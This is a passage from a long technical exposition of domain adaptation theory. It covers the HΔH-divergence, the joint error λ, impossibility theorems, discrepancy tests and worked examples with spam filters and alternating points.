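The third came from structural correspondence learning, a method by Blitzer and two colleagues. It picks out "pivot" features that are frequent in both domains and describes the other features by how often they occur together with the pivots. A low-rank approximation of these counts provides the 200 directions. Different words that behave similarly in the two domains should end up with similar representations.

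For each representation, a linear tagger and a linear domain classifier gave the following results. The Huber loss is the tagger's training loss, which stands in for its source error. The last column is calculated from the A-distance.

| Representation | Huber loss | Estimated A-distance | Target error | Implied error of the domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 | 0.051 |
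| Random projections | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 | 0.444 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.447 |

With the original features, the domain classifier could tell financial from biomedical text about 95% of the time. Random projections and structural correspondence learning both made the domains nearly indistinguishable to a linear classifier, but their target errors were very different. Random projections mixed the domains by discarding information that the tagger needed, which raised the training loss. Structural correspondence learning kept most of that information and had the lowest target error.

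In Ben-David and colleagues' table, random projections have an error rate of 0.561, against 0.253 for the original features. In their discussion, they write that random projections gave a much lower error rate than the original features. This is probably a slip, since elsewhere in the paper they argue from the theory that random projections should perform poorly.

The experiment supports the idea that a representation needs both low source error and low divergence. It is weaker evidence that the estimated distance predicts the size of the target error. Structural correspondence learning lowered the A-distance from 1.796 to 0.211, but the target error fell by less than four percentage points. Half of 1.796 is about 0.9, far above the actual target error of 0.253.

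Part of the fall in distance may also come from the number of features, since a linear classifier has many more ways to separate two samples with 3 million features than with 200. The experiment covered only one pair of domains and three representations, and the authors noted that they had not examined how accurate their approximate distance was. They proposed learning a representation that directly minimises a combination of the distance and the training loss, an approach that later became a common way to train neural networks.

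### Searching for classifiers that disagree on the target

Searching over pairs of classifiers removes the gap between d_H and d_HΔH. The search trains two classifiers, h and h′, to agree on source inputs and disagree on target inputs. Together they form a domain classifier that labels an input "target" whenever they disagree on it. If they disagree on 5% of source inputs and 65% of target inputs, its error is ½(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.2, and the estimate is 2(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 1.2, twice the difference of 0.6 between the two disagreement rates. The search may miss the best pair, so the estimate is still a lower bound on d_HΔH.

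In practice the provider wants to know about one particular filter, so that filter can stay fixed during the search. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method of this kind that Rosenfeld and Garg introduced in 2023. That method takes a trained classifier ĥ and trains a second network, the critic. The critic's loss penalizes departures from ĥ's label on source inputs and, on target inputs, high scores for ĥ's label relative to the other labels. The rate at which the critic and ĥ disagree on the target, minus the rate on the source, then replaces half the divergence.

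The method turns this lower bound into a bound on the target error by assuming that the critic shows at least as large a difference in disagreement with ĥ as the ideal joint hypothesis does. The critic therefore does not have to be the worst possible classifier. The assumption is plausible because training pushes the critic to increase this difference, while nobody chose the correct labels to do so. But checking it requires target labels.

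In return, the sampling term becomes small. With n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs, it is

√( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

For 5,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.039, compared with 9.7 in the 2010 theorem for the product reviews. The formula doesn't include the VC dimension because it covers only two fixed classifiers, so their disagreement should be measured on inputs that weren't used to train the critic. The bound still contains λ, which Mishra and Liu, like Rosenfeld and Garg, set to zero by assuming one correct labelling for both domains.

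Mishra and Liu found that where the domains overlap, the critic is trained to agree with ĥ on source inputs and disagree with it on very similar target inputs. This makes training unstable, and the critic disagrees more than it should. To fix this, they weight each target input's disagreement loss by a domain classifier's probability that the input comes from the target, so target inputs that look like source inputs count for little. Across several datasets and training methods, this gave tighter bounds that were still reliable.

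The change requires a second assumption, that within the overlap ĥ disagrees with the ideal joint hypothesis no more often on the target than on the source. This can fail when inputs that ĥ gets wrong appear in both domains but are more common in the target. For example, the wrongly flagged order confirmations in the first section are rare at work and common at home, so the assumption is false if the overlap includes them.

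In *Trust-Aware Joint Feature-Prediction Discrepancy for Robust Domain Adaptation* (2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues avoid the search. They compare the features and predicted label probabilities of each target input with the averages for the source class it seems to belong to, and give less weight to uncertain predictions. They report that this measure correlates with the target error. They also prove that d_HΔH is at most a multiple of the measure plus a constant, but they do not say how large the constant is. Since d_HΔH never exceeds 2, a constant of 2 would satisfy the inequality for any measure, so the result gives no usable limit.

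### Certifying that the divergence is small

Some recent theoretical work provides upper bounds under strong assumptions about the source. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) give the first proof that computing the largest disagreement gap over all pairs is hard in general. They then hold the trained classifier fixed and compare it only with classifiers in a chosen neighbourhood. Their algorithms either accept the target data, which certifies with high probability that the gap is small, or reject it, which guarantees nothing about the gap. The algorithms must also accept with high probability when source and target inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a test that always rejects.

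One of these tests applies to classifiers that combine several linear conditions, with source inputs from a Gaussian distribution. In this setting, a trained classifier that rarely disagrees with the correct one must have a boundary close to the correct boundary everywhere, so any serious mistakes on the target must involve inputs near the boundary. The test only has to count the target inputs near it, and runs in polynomial time.

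Another test covers classes in which each classifier lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on average under the source distribution. It compares averages on the source and target, such as the correlation between the trained classifier's output and products of a few input features. If these averages match, no classifier in the class can have a large gap, so the test doesn't need to search the class.

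The running time can still be impractical. For a single linear condition with d Gaussian features, Stavropoulos gives a running time of roughly d^(1/ε²), where ε is the permitted excess error. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100. Stavropoulos also proves that, for a stricter version of the task, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε for a broad family of algorithms.

The stricter version replaces the source error and the divergence with one quantity, the *shift multiaccuracy error*:

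sup_{f ∈ H} ( Pr_{x∼D_T}[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − ε_S(f) )

This quantity is small if h disagrees with each classifier f on the target at most slightly more often than f errs on the source. The target error of h is at most this quantity plus λ, which follows from taking f to be the ideal joint hypothesis h*. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with h* on the target plus ε_T(h*). Subtracting and adding ε_S(h*) turns this bound into the difference in the definition for f = h*, plus λ.

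A learner can estimate the shift multiaccuracy error from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and can minimise it directly. This removes one source of looseness in the classical proof. When source and target are identical and the best classifier has an error of 5%, the classical bound is 0.15. A predictor trained for multiaccuracy, which may be randomised, has a bound of 0.10 plus a small allowance for imperfect training. Evaluating the shift multiaccuracy error still requires a search over the whole class.

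In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) use "H-divergence" to mean the largest difference between a classifier's error rates in two domains. They refine it by considering only classifiers whose error is at most τ in at least one of the two. They aim to bound how many domains a learner must sample to do well on new ones.

The overlapping intervals from the previous section show how much this can help. Over all thresholds, the largest difference between source and target error is 0.4. With τ = 0.1, only thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8 remain, and the largest difference is 0.1, which equals the target error of the source-trained classifier. At τ = 0.2, the largest difference returns to 0.4 because every threshold below 0.5 has a target error of exactly 0.2. The comparison therefore includes the classifier that labels every input 1, whose source error is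 0.6. Unlike d_HΔH, this divergence is defined by error rates, so computing it requires labels from both domains.

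## What does the joint error measure?

The divergence compares only the inputs of the two domains, so the target's correct labels enter the bound only through λ. λ can be large for two reasons. The same input may have different labels in the two domains, so no classifier can be right in both. Or the labels may never conflict, but H contains no classifier that predicts them accurately in both domains.

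Suppose the email provider had correctly labelled messages from both domains and mixed them in equal numbers. A filter's error rate on the mixture would be the average of its source and target errors, so λ is twice the lowest error rate that any member of H achieves on the mixture. In the invented spam figures λ is 0.05, so the best filter misclassifies 2.5% of the mixed mail. *From Approximation to Emergence* aptly calls λ the "shared-solution error" and describes it as irreducible, which is true only while H stays fixed.

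### Conflicting labels

Suppose that every input has a definite correct label, 0 or 1, in each domain, and let C be the set of inputs that the two domains label differently. A classifier gives each input in C one label, which is wrong in one of the domains. With φ_S and φ_T for the densities of the two input distributions, the cheaper of the two possible mistakes at x costs min(φ_S(x), φ_T(x)). Adding up these costs gives a lower limit that holds for every hypothesis class:

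λ ≥ ∫_C min(φ_S(x), φ_T(x)) dx

In the earlier example of overlapping intervals, the correct threshold is 0.6 in the source and 0.7 in the target. Inputs between these values have different correct labels in the two domains. Both densities are 1 there, so the integral is 0.1, which equals λ.

Conflict occurs on its own when the labels change but the distribution of inputs does not. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, call this concept shift. Their example is a system that predicts whether a patient with flu will recover or develop complications, where the definition of a complication changes after training. If the new definition changes the correct label for 8% of patients, the divergence is zero, but λ is at least 0.08 for any class of classifiers.

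When the densities differ, the integral can be much smaller than the target error the conflict causes. The order confirmations from the first section make up 0.5% of the mail at work and 30% at home. Suppose now that they are spam at work but not at home. The best joint filter lets them through and errs on 0.5% of the work mail, so the conflict adds only 0.005 to λ. A filter trained at work flags them all and misclassifies 30% of the home mail.

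The bound still covers this error, but through the divergence term rather than λ. The two filters disagree on 0.5% of the work mail and 30% of the home mail, so half the divergence is at least 0.295 if H contains both. So λ can be small even when a labelling conflict gives the source-trained classifier a high target error.

The integral is also never larger than the labelling gap in the simpler theorem with total variation, and it can be much smaller. For definite labels, that gap is the smaller of the probabilities that the two domains give to C. Suppose the domains disagree about two kinds of message. The first makes up 10% of the work mail and 1% of the home mail, and the second makes up 1% of the work mail and 10% of the home mail. The labelling gap is 0.11. But a filter can use the work label for the first kind and the home label for the second, so the disagreement causes errors on only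 1% of the mail in each domain and adds only 0.02 to λ.

Labels that are uncertain within each domain raise λ too, even without conflict. If seven in ten recipients of a newsletter would call it spam, flagging it is wrong for the other three. A newsletter of this kind that makes up 10% of the mail in both domains adds 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 to λ, whatever H is. For fractional labels in general, the lower limit becomes

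λ ≥ ∫ min{ φ_S f_S + φ_T f_T , φ_S (1 − f_S) + φ_T (1 − f_T) } dx

where the first expression is the cost of answering 0 at an input and the second is the cost of answering 1.

### What the hypothesis class adds

With definite labels, a learner free to use any function could reach the lower limit exactly. At each input in C it would choose the label of the domain where that input is more common, and everywhere else it would use the shared label. Any excess of λ over the limit is therefore due to H:

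λ = ∫_C min(φ_S, φ_T) dx + shortfall of H

The shortfall is the smallest excess error of any classifier in H. A classifier's excess error is the total of φ_S + φ_T over the points where it gets a shared label wrong, plus the total of |φ_S − φ_T| over the points in C where it chooses the label that adds more error. As H grows, the shortfall can fall but not rise, and the conflict stays the same.

Two limits help to locate λ. Let h_S and h_T be the members of H with the lowest source error and the lowest target error. Then

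ε_S(h_S) + ε_T(h_T) ≤ λ ≤ min{ ε_S(h_S) + ε_T(h_S), ε_S(h_T) + ε_T(h_T) }

The lower limit holds because no classifier in H can have lower error in a domain than that domain's best classifier. The upper limit holds because h_S and h_T are candidates for the ideal joint hypothesis. If one classifier is best in both domains, the limits are equal.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives two examples that separate conflict from shortfall. Its threshold classifiers label an input 1 if it lies *below* the threshold. Source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and label 1 elsewhere. Target inputs are uniform between 0.95 and 1. (These numbers come from setting the paper's free parameter to 0.05.) The target labels are all 1 in one example, following the source rule, and all 0 in the other.

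The best threshold on the source is 0.85, with an error of 0.05, because it wrongly labels everything above 0.95 as 0. If the domains share a rule, this classifier gets every target input wrong. Under the same rule, the classifier that labels everything 1 has a source error of 0.10 and no target error, so λ is 0.10. All of λ is shortfall, because a threshold classifier can switch from 1 to 0 along the line but cannot switch back to 1.

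With the target labels reversed, the threshold 0.85 makes no target errors and λ is 0.05. All of λ comes from conflict, because the interval above 0.95 has probability 0.05 under the source and the opposite label there. Half the divergence is 0.95 in both examples. The bound for the source-trained classifier is therefore 1.10 in one example, where its actual target error is 1, and 1.05 in the other, where its actual target error is 0.

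The difference matters for re-weighting, a common remedy that gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. Here it makes the learner concentrate on source examples above 0.95, all of which have the label 1. This corrects every target mistake when the rule is shared, but when the labels conflict, it turns a classifier with no target errors into one that is wrong on every target example. Ben-David and colleagues point out that λ and the divergence hardly change between the two examples, so neither indicates whether re-weighting will help.

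A large λ also implies a minimum target error for some classifiers. Since λ is the smallest possible sum of the two errors, every h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≥ λ − ε_S(h)

Kouw and Loog write that a source-trained classifier can never be approximately correct on the target if the joint error is too large. The inequality supports this when the source error is small, but not when the source itself is hard to classify. In the example with reversed labels, changing the free parameter can bring λ close to 0.25, all of it from source errors, while the source-trained classifier still makes no mistakes on the target.

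### Twelve alternating points

In another example from the same paper, λ accounts for nearly all of the bound. Twelve evenly spaced points on a line alternate between the target and the source, starting with the target. The six target points are labeled 1, and the six source points are labeled 0. Each domain is uniform over its points, and H is again the class of thresholds that assign the label 1 to everything on their left.

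A learner with source data sees only the label 0. The classifier that always predicts 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The labels do not conflict, because no point belongs to both domains. One rule labels every point correctly, so this is a case of covariate shift.

Two thresholds disagree on an interval. Source and target points alternate, so any interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other. Half the divergence is therefore 1/6.

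To find λ, count the mistakes of a threshold with k points to its left:

- If k is even, it wrongly labels k/2 source points 1 and 6 − k/2 target points 0. That is six mistakes, so its two errors sum to 1.
- If k is odd, it makes (k − 1)/2 source mistakes and 6 − (k + 1)/2 target mistakes. That is five mistakes, a sum of 5/6.

So λ is 5/6, and the bound for the classifier that always answers 0 is

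0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1

which is exactly its target error. All of λ is shortfall. Each domain is easy on its own, because always answering 0 is perfect on the source and always answering 1 is perfect on the target. Fitting a classifier to either domain separately would not reveal the problem.

With n points in each domain, half the divergence is 1/n and the joint error λ is 1 − 1/n. For n = 1,000, these are 0.001 and 0.999, so thresholds can barely separate the domains, even though the source-trained classifier misclassifies every target point.

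Ben-David and colleagues give approximate constants for this example. They write ξ for the spacing between neighbouring points and state the divergence as ξ and λ as 1 − ξ. Their picture has twelve points with a spacing of 2/23, so these values are about 0.087 and 0.913. Redko and colleagues repeat them in their survey. The exact values are about 0.167 for half the divergence and 0.833 for λ. The approximation correctly has the divergence go to 0 and λ to 1 as the spacing shrinks, but it gives only about half the true distance between the domains.

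The domains in this example have no points in common, but the paper notes that adding a very small probability at the missing points would not change the outcome. If 1% of each domain's probability moves to the other domain's points, with the labels kept the same, the equal mixture of the two domains does not change, so λ is still exactly 5/6. The classifier that always answers 0 now has a source error of 0.01 and a target error of 0.99, and the bound is about 1.007.

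Ben-David and colleagues also build one of their impossibility theorems on these alternating points, which the next section explains.

### How the choice of class divides the bound

The twelve points and their labels can stay fixed while H changes. The table gives the bound for the classifier that always outputs 0, which belongs to every class listed.

| Hypothesis class | Source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Bound |
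|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two constant classifiers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thresholds | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Label 1 on at most one interval | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 |
| Label 1 on at most three intervals | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| All functions | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If H contains only the two constant functions, the divergence is zero, as in the previous section, but each function is wrong on one whole domain. If H contains all functions, it includes the correct rule, so λ is zero, but half the divergence is 1 because the domains share no points.

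Adding classifiers to H never lowers the divergence and never raises λ. Rearranging the theorem shows how far the trade can go. For every h in H,

½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ ≥ ε_T(h) − ε_S(h)

The right-hand side is 1 for the classifier that always predicts 0, so no class containing this classifier can bring the sum of the two terms below 1. The source data provide no information about the labels of the target points, and changing H only changes which term reflects the missing information. If H contains only constant classifiers, all of it is in λ, which depends on labels that the learner does not have. If H contains all functions and the source and target share a labeling rule, λ must be zero, but the divergence is so large that the bound allows any target error.

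The two interval classes do worse than either extreme. A classifier that labels three intervals 1 can pick out three target points, which reduces λ to 1/2. But two such classifiers can pick out disjoint sets of three target points, so they disagree on all six target points and on no source points. This puts the divergence at its maximum while λ is still large.

Leaving out classifiers with high source error made the bound exact for the overlapping intervals, but it does not help here. If the class contains all functions, those that make no source errors can still label the target points in any way, so half the divergence stays at 1. If the class contains only thresholds, those that make no source errors give just two distinct labellings of the points, which differ on a single target point. Half the divergence is still 1/6 and λ is still 5/6.

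The table leaves out the sampling term, which, as Redko and colleagues note, also grows with the richness of H.

### Why a shared labelling rule is not enough

A shared labelling rule does not guarantee a small λ, although papers on domain adaptation often infer that it makes λ zero, or at least small. In the alternating-points example, both domains share one rule and λ is 5/6. A shared rule removes conflict between the domains' labels, but H may still contain no hypothesis with low error on both domains.

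The inference appears in a lemma by Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*. They classify graphs, such as molecules, by first extracting the part that determines the label, for example a functional group responsible for a chemical property. Their lemma restates the bound and adds that λ is zero if the labelling function is the same in every environment. The lemma also needs an assumption made separately in the paper, that the classifier is powerful enough to model the true relationship between the extracted part and the label.

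The joint error λ can be large even when the source and target domains are identical. Suppose that, in every environment, a molecule has a certain property exactly when it contains one of two functional groups but not both, and that the four possible combinations are equally common in the source and the target. A linear classifier on two yes-or-no features can label at most three of the four combinations correctly. The lowest error it can reach is 0.25 in each domain, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 0.5.

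Mishra and Liu also set λ to zero. They identify the shared correct labelling with the ideal joint hypothesis, a step they say is justified in most practical cases. The ideal joint hypothesis belongs to H by definition, so they assume both that the domains share a correct labelling and that H contains it. The second assumption is more plausible for large neural networks than for thresholds, but it needs separate justification.

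If the shared rule gives definite labels and some classifier in H disagrees with it on a fraction a of source inputs and a fraction b of target inputs, then λ is at most a + b. For λ to be small, the same classifier has to be close to the rule in both domains, and having one good classifier for each domain isn't enough, as the alternating points show.

λ originally described how well a single member of H could fit both domains. The 2006 theorem assumed one labelling rule, so the domains could not conflict on the original inputs. Ben-David and colleagues called this rule "λ-close" to H if some member of H had a combined error of at most λ. Later papers gave each domain its own labelling function, and λ then also included conflict between the two functions. Redko and colleagues describe λ as the term that reflects the divergence between the labelling functions, which fits this later addition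 better than the original meaning.

The 2006 paper also explains why domain adaptation needs an explicit assumption of this kind. When learning from one distribution, we can detect that a class is too poor because all its members have high error on a large enough training sample. In domain adaptation, a labeling rule can agree with a member of H on the source and still be far from every member of H on the target, so low source error does not show that H is adequate for the target.

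Ben-David and colleagues believed that such rules do not occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough, because the correct rule is usually "similarly simple" in both domains. A richer class makes a small λ more plausible but also raises the divergence, so it doesn't necessarily improve the bound.

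## Why can the joint error not be estimated without target labels?

The joint error λ depends on the target's correct labels, and the learner's data can be compatible with very different labels. In the example of the twelve alternating points, the six source points are labeled 0, the six target points are labeled 1, and λ is 5/6. If the same six target points were all labeled 0 instead, the classifier that always answers 0 would be correct on all twelve points, so λ would be 0.

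The learner receives labelled source points and unlabelled target points. These data have the same distribution in both cases, because the cases differ only in the target labels. The same is therefore true of anything calculated from the data, such as a domain classifier's error or a network's average confidence on target inputs. Any estimate of λ is at least 5/12 away from at least one of the two true values.

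A cautious upper limit on λ doesn't solve the problem, because a limit that holds for the first target in 95% of samples must be at least 5/6 in those samples. It will then be just as high for the second target, where λ is 0. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since even a learner that knew both input distributions and every source label exactly couldn't tell which of the two targets it had.

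Source labels give a lower limit on the joint error λ, since λ is at least the smallest source error of any hypothesis in H, but bounding the target error requires an upper limit. Redko and colleagues call λ and similar terms "nonestimable". In their survey's table of learning bounds, 16 of the 24 entries contain such a term.

### Why a small divergence is not enough

The classical bound applies to a learner that only fits the source data. In their impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues asked whether a learner that also uses the unlabelled target inputs could succeed without a small divergence or a small λ. They say that a condition *suffices* for domain adaptation if a single learner succeeds on every task that meets it. Success means that for every ε and δ there are sample sizes, the same for all these tasks, at which the learner's target error is at most ε above that of the best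 classifier in H, with probability at least 1 − δ.

They prove, in one of their two theorems, that covariate shift together with a small HΔH-divergence is not enough to guarantee a low target error. The theorem applies to every hypothesis class of finite VC dimension over an infinite set of inputs. For any ε > 0, there are a labelled source distribution and a target input distribution whose divergence is at most ε. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling rule shared by both domains then gives the learner a target error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

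The proof uses the alternating points and the two targets above:

1. Take enough points to bring the divergence below ε. With n points in each domain, half the divergence is 1/n.
2. Consider two labelling rules that agree on the source points. One gives every target point the label 1, and the other gives every target point the label 0.
3. Whatever classifier the learner outputs, each target point is wrong under exactly one of the two rules. The two possible target errors therefore sum to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.
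4. The learner's data have the same distribution under both rules. So under at least one rule, the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. Choose that rule.

The learner may know both input distributions in advance, because only the labelling rule depends on the learner. No learner can guarantee a target error substantially below 1/2, the expected error from tossing a coin for each target point. Under each rule, one of the two constant classifiers in H makes no target errors, so the choice of H does not cause this limit.

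The paper sketches this proof only for thresholds. For another class of finite VC dimension, one can take a set of distinct inputs that is large relative to the VC dimension and split it at random into a source half and a target half. If the set is large enough, uniform convergence ensures that no two classifiers in the class disagree much more often on one half than on the other. The halves share no inputs, so the source labels do not determine the target labels.

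A similar construction shows how a moderate λ limits the target error a learner can guarantee. Suppose each domain has 1,000 points and every source point has the label 0. In the first case, the 100 leftmost target points have the label 1 and the other 900 have the label 0. In the second, all target points have the label 0. Half the divergence is 0.001 in both cases, but λ is 0.099 in the first and 0 in the second. Any classifier's target errors in the two cases sum to at least 0.1, so no learner can guarantee an error below 0.05. For the classifier that always predicts 0, the bound is 0.1 in the first case. The bound's dependence on λ is therefore correct to within a factor of about two in the worst case, even for learners that use the target inputs.

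### Why a small joint error is not enough

The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ together do not suffice either. Its proof adapts the pair of examples from the previous section, in which the target inputs lie above 0.95 and their labels are either all 1 or all 0. The all-0 labels contradicted the source labels, so that example violated covariate shift.

Ben-David and colleagues remove the contradiction by replacing the interval above 0.95 with alternating points. The source has every other point, all labeled 1, and the target has the points in between. The domains then share no inputs, so a single labeling rule can fit both domains under either choice of target labels. Any classifier's two possible target errors still sum to 1, and the rest of the argument is the same.

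| Construction | Target labels | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Target error of the source-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve alternating points | all 1 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Twelve alternating points | all 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Target above 0.95 | all 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Target above 0.95 | all 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the first construction, requiring a small λ would exclude the target on which the source-trained classifier fails. In the second, λ is small for both targets, so the requirement excludes neither. There, the large divergence is a sign that the classifier may fail, and the learner can detect this divergence from unlabelled data.

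Some learners may refuse a task after examining the target inputs, as the tests in the section on the divergence do. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as a way to make the guarantee falsifiable. This works for the divergence, but a test that uses no target labels must accept the two alternating-point targets equally often.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

A small divergence and a small λ do suffice together, even for a learner that ignores the target inputs. With enough source data, the learner finds a classifier whose source error is within some small ε′ of the lowest in H. The lowest source error is at most λ, so the bound gives

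ε_T(h) ≤ (λ + ε′) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ = 2λ + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + ε′

If λ and ε′ are at most 0.01 and half the divergence is at most 0.02, the target error is at most 0.05. The required source sample size depends only on the VC dimension, ε′ and δ. The argument does not use covariate shift. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is redundant when λ and the divergence are both small, and that it cannot replace either condition when they are not.

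They call both conditions necessary, but only in the sense that dropping either one leaves a pair of conditions that does not suffice. An individual task can violate either one and still be easy. In the last row of the table, half the divergence is 0.95, yet the source-trained classifier makes no target errors. Now suppose that source and target are identical and the labels are so noisy that the best classifier errs on 20% of inputs. Then λ is 0.40, yet source data are exactly as good as target data.

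The word "necessary" also does not rule out guarantees based on other assumptions. Redko and colleagues present a guarantee for a classifier that gives each target input the label of the nearest source example. It assumes covariate shift, a minimum distance between inputs with opposite labels, and a source that gives every region at least a fixed fraction of its target probability. The guarantee contains neither λ nor the divergence, but it can require very large samples. Suppose there are two features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, inputs with opposite labels are at least 0.1 apart, and the fixed fraction is one half. The formula then requires about 12 trillion labelled source examples to guarantee a target error of at most 0.1 with probability 0.95.

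### What changes when the domains overlap

In both constructions, the source and target inputs do not overlap. If they do overlap and covariate shift holds, source examples can reveal target labels. Suppose that 1% of the source's probability lies on the six target points. A source sample of 1,000 will then contain about ten examples at those points, and the learner can tell from their labels which of the two targets it faces. Without covariate shift, the same points could have different labels in the target, so the ten examples would not identify it.

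It also depends on the learner recognising that an input belongs to both domains. Ben-David and colleagues note that in realistic problems the same input is unlikely to appear in both samples, because there are far more possible inputs than sampled ones.

A later theorem by Ben-David and Urner, which Redko and colleagues present, gives the sample size this can require. Its conditions look ideal. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as likely in the source as in the target, H contains only the two constant classifiers, the divergence is zero, and one of the constants is perfect on the target. A single labelled target example would reveal which one. Without target labels, no learner can succeed on all such tasks unless the two samples together contain at least

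√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| )

inputs, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 775,000.

The same obstacle affects estimates of λ. Suppose half of a trillion possible messages are spam, in no pattern that a learner could discover, and the source is uniform over all of them. The target is uniform over either the spam alone or all the messages. If the only available classifiers are the two constant ones, λ is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the cases apart, the provider could look for target messages that also occur in the source sample and use their source labels. With 10,000 messages from each domain, the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 10,000.

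### Testing the classifier directly

Target labels remove the difficulty, but they also remove much of the need for the bound. With n labelled target inputs that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality puts a fixed classifier's true target error within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of its measured error, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.043. If a filter misclassifies 50 of 1,000 messages from the new user, its error rate on this user's mail is between about 0.7% and 9.3%. This calculation requires no source data, no divergence and no assumption about λ. For the invented spam filter in the first section, the bound was 24%.

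Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge in their 2010 paper that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any classifier in H achieves, so the natural way to prove that λ is at most 0.05 is to find a classifier in H whose two errors sum to at most 0.05. That classifier's own target error is then at most 0.05. The bound for any other classifier adds a source error and a divergence to the same 0.05, so it can never give a better guarantee than using the classifier already found.

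Estimating λ is also harder than testing one classifier, because it requires a search over H. The margin of 0.043 applies to a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the test labels. If we also use the same 1,000 labels to choose the classifier, the margin must hold for every classifier in H at once. For straight lines in a plane, the VC formula in the first section gives a margin of about 0.33.

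Finding λ may also be computationally infeasible, because it requires the best classifier for an equal mixture of the two domains. For linear classifiers, this is in general as hard as finding the best domain classifier. Imperfect training harms the estimate of λ less than it harms the divergence estimate, because an imperfect classifier's source and target errors sum to at least λ and so still give a valid upper limit. A high limit may result from a large λ or from poor training.

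A few target labels can still improve training when combined with source data, which is the subject of the next section.

### The "similarly simple" defence

If nobody can measure λ in advance, anyone using the bound needs a reason to believe that λ is small. In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues based this assumption on their belief that the correct rule is usually "similarly simple" in both domains.

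This claim is about the tasks people face, so the impossibility theorems do not refute it. But the defence needs one simple rule that is accurate in both domains, and simplicity within each domain does not guarantee that. With the alternating points and the first target, the rule is constant within each domain, yet λ is 5/6.

An expert may be able to judge part of this. The impossibility paper says that a domain expert should have a reliable sense of whether a domain adaptation assumption holds, as one of its requirements for a good assumption. For spam, an expert could have the same people label mail from several users and check whether they apply the same standards. This would reveal conflicting labels, but it wouldn't show that H contains a filter that follows those standards.

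Earlier pairs of domains with labels on both sides would provide stronger evidence. The email provider could take past users who did mark their mail, train a joint filter for each, and test it on held-out messages from both domains. If it did this for 59 randomly chosen users and found λ below 0.05 every time, it could be 95% confident that λ is below 0.05 for at least 95% of the users in that population. To apply this result to a new user, the provider must assume that the user comes from the same population. This is again an assumption about labels, but a more concrete one than a general belief in simplicity.

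Published experiments can also put an upper bound on λ, because the source and target errors of any classifier in the class sum to at least λ. Burns and Steinhardt tested a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It correctly classified 94.8% of the original images and an average of 72.3% of images with added noise, blur and similar damage. Its two error rates sum to 0.329, so λ is at most 0.329 for any class that contains the network. Training on both kinds of image might give a much lower sum. In the 2006 tagging experiment, the best tagger mislabelled 21.6% of the target words, so that result does not establish a small λ either.

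Adaptation without target labels often works, but this is weaker evidence. Burns and Steinhardt studied a method that uses unlabelled target images to recompute the averages and variances with which a trained network rescales its internal values. The method raised accuracy from 72.3% to 83.6% on the damaged CIFAR-10 images, but lowered it from 65.0% to 52.5% when they instead blacked out a wide border around each image. Neither change usually alters what an image shows, so the correct labels stay nearly the same. Success on one natural shift therefore did not guarantee success on another.

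### Does the bound say anything when λ is zero?

Even if the defence is right and λ is zero, there remains the objection of Burns and Steinhardt, introduced in the section on the proof, that the bound can be uninformative. Their argument writes the divergence as the largest disagreement gap between h* and any other classifier. With λ = 0, disagreement with h* is the same as error, which gives

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + sup_{h′ ∈ H} |ε_T(h′) − ε_S(h′)|

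which they call still uninformative. In this form, the last term requires target labels, and anyone who had them could measure ε_T(h) directly.

But the HΔH-divergence in the theorem ranges over all pairs of hypotheses in H, so it requires no target labels and is at least as large as the version that fixes h*.

Suppose source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, target inputs are uniform between 0.1 and 1.1, and the correct threshold is 0.6 in both domains. Then λ is zero. The largest difference between an interval's source and target probabilities is 0.1, so half the divergence is 0.1. A threshold with no source error therefore has a target error of at most 0.1, and deriving this limit requires no target labels. The bound is not a tautology, because it rules out target errors above 0.1.

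The limit depends on assuming that λ is zero. If all the target labels were reversed, the learner's data would be the same, but the threshold 0.6 would misclassify every target input.

The practical part of the objection is stronger. When the 2006 tagging experiment used the original features, half the estimated divergence was far above the actual target error, so the bound would have been loose even if λ were zero.

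### Replacing the worst case with a prior

The impossibility theorems concern the labelling rule on which a given learner does worst. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) instead assumes that the source distribution, the target distribution and a labelling rule shared by both are drawn at random from a known prior. It evaluates a learner by its average target error over these draws, so rare but difficult tasks have little effect on the average.

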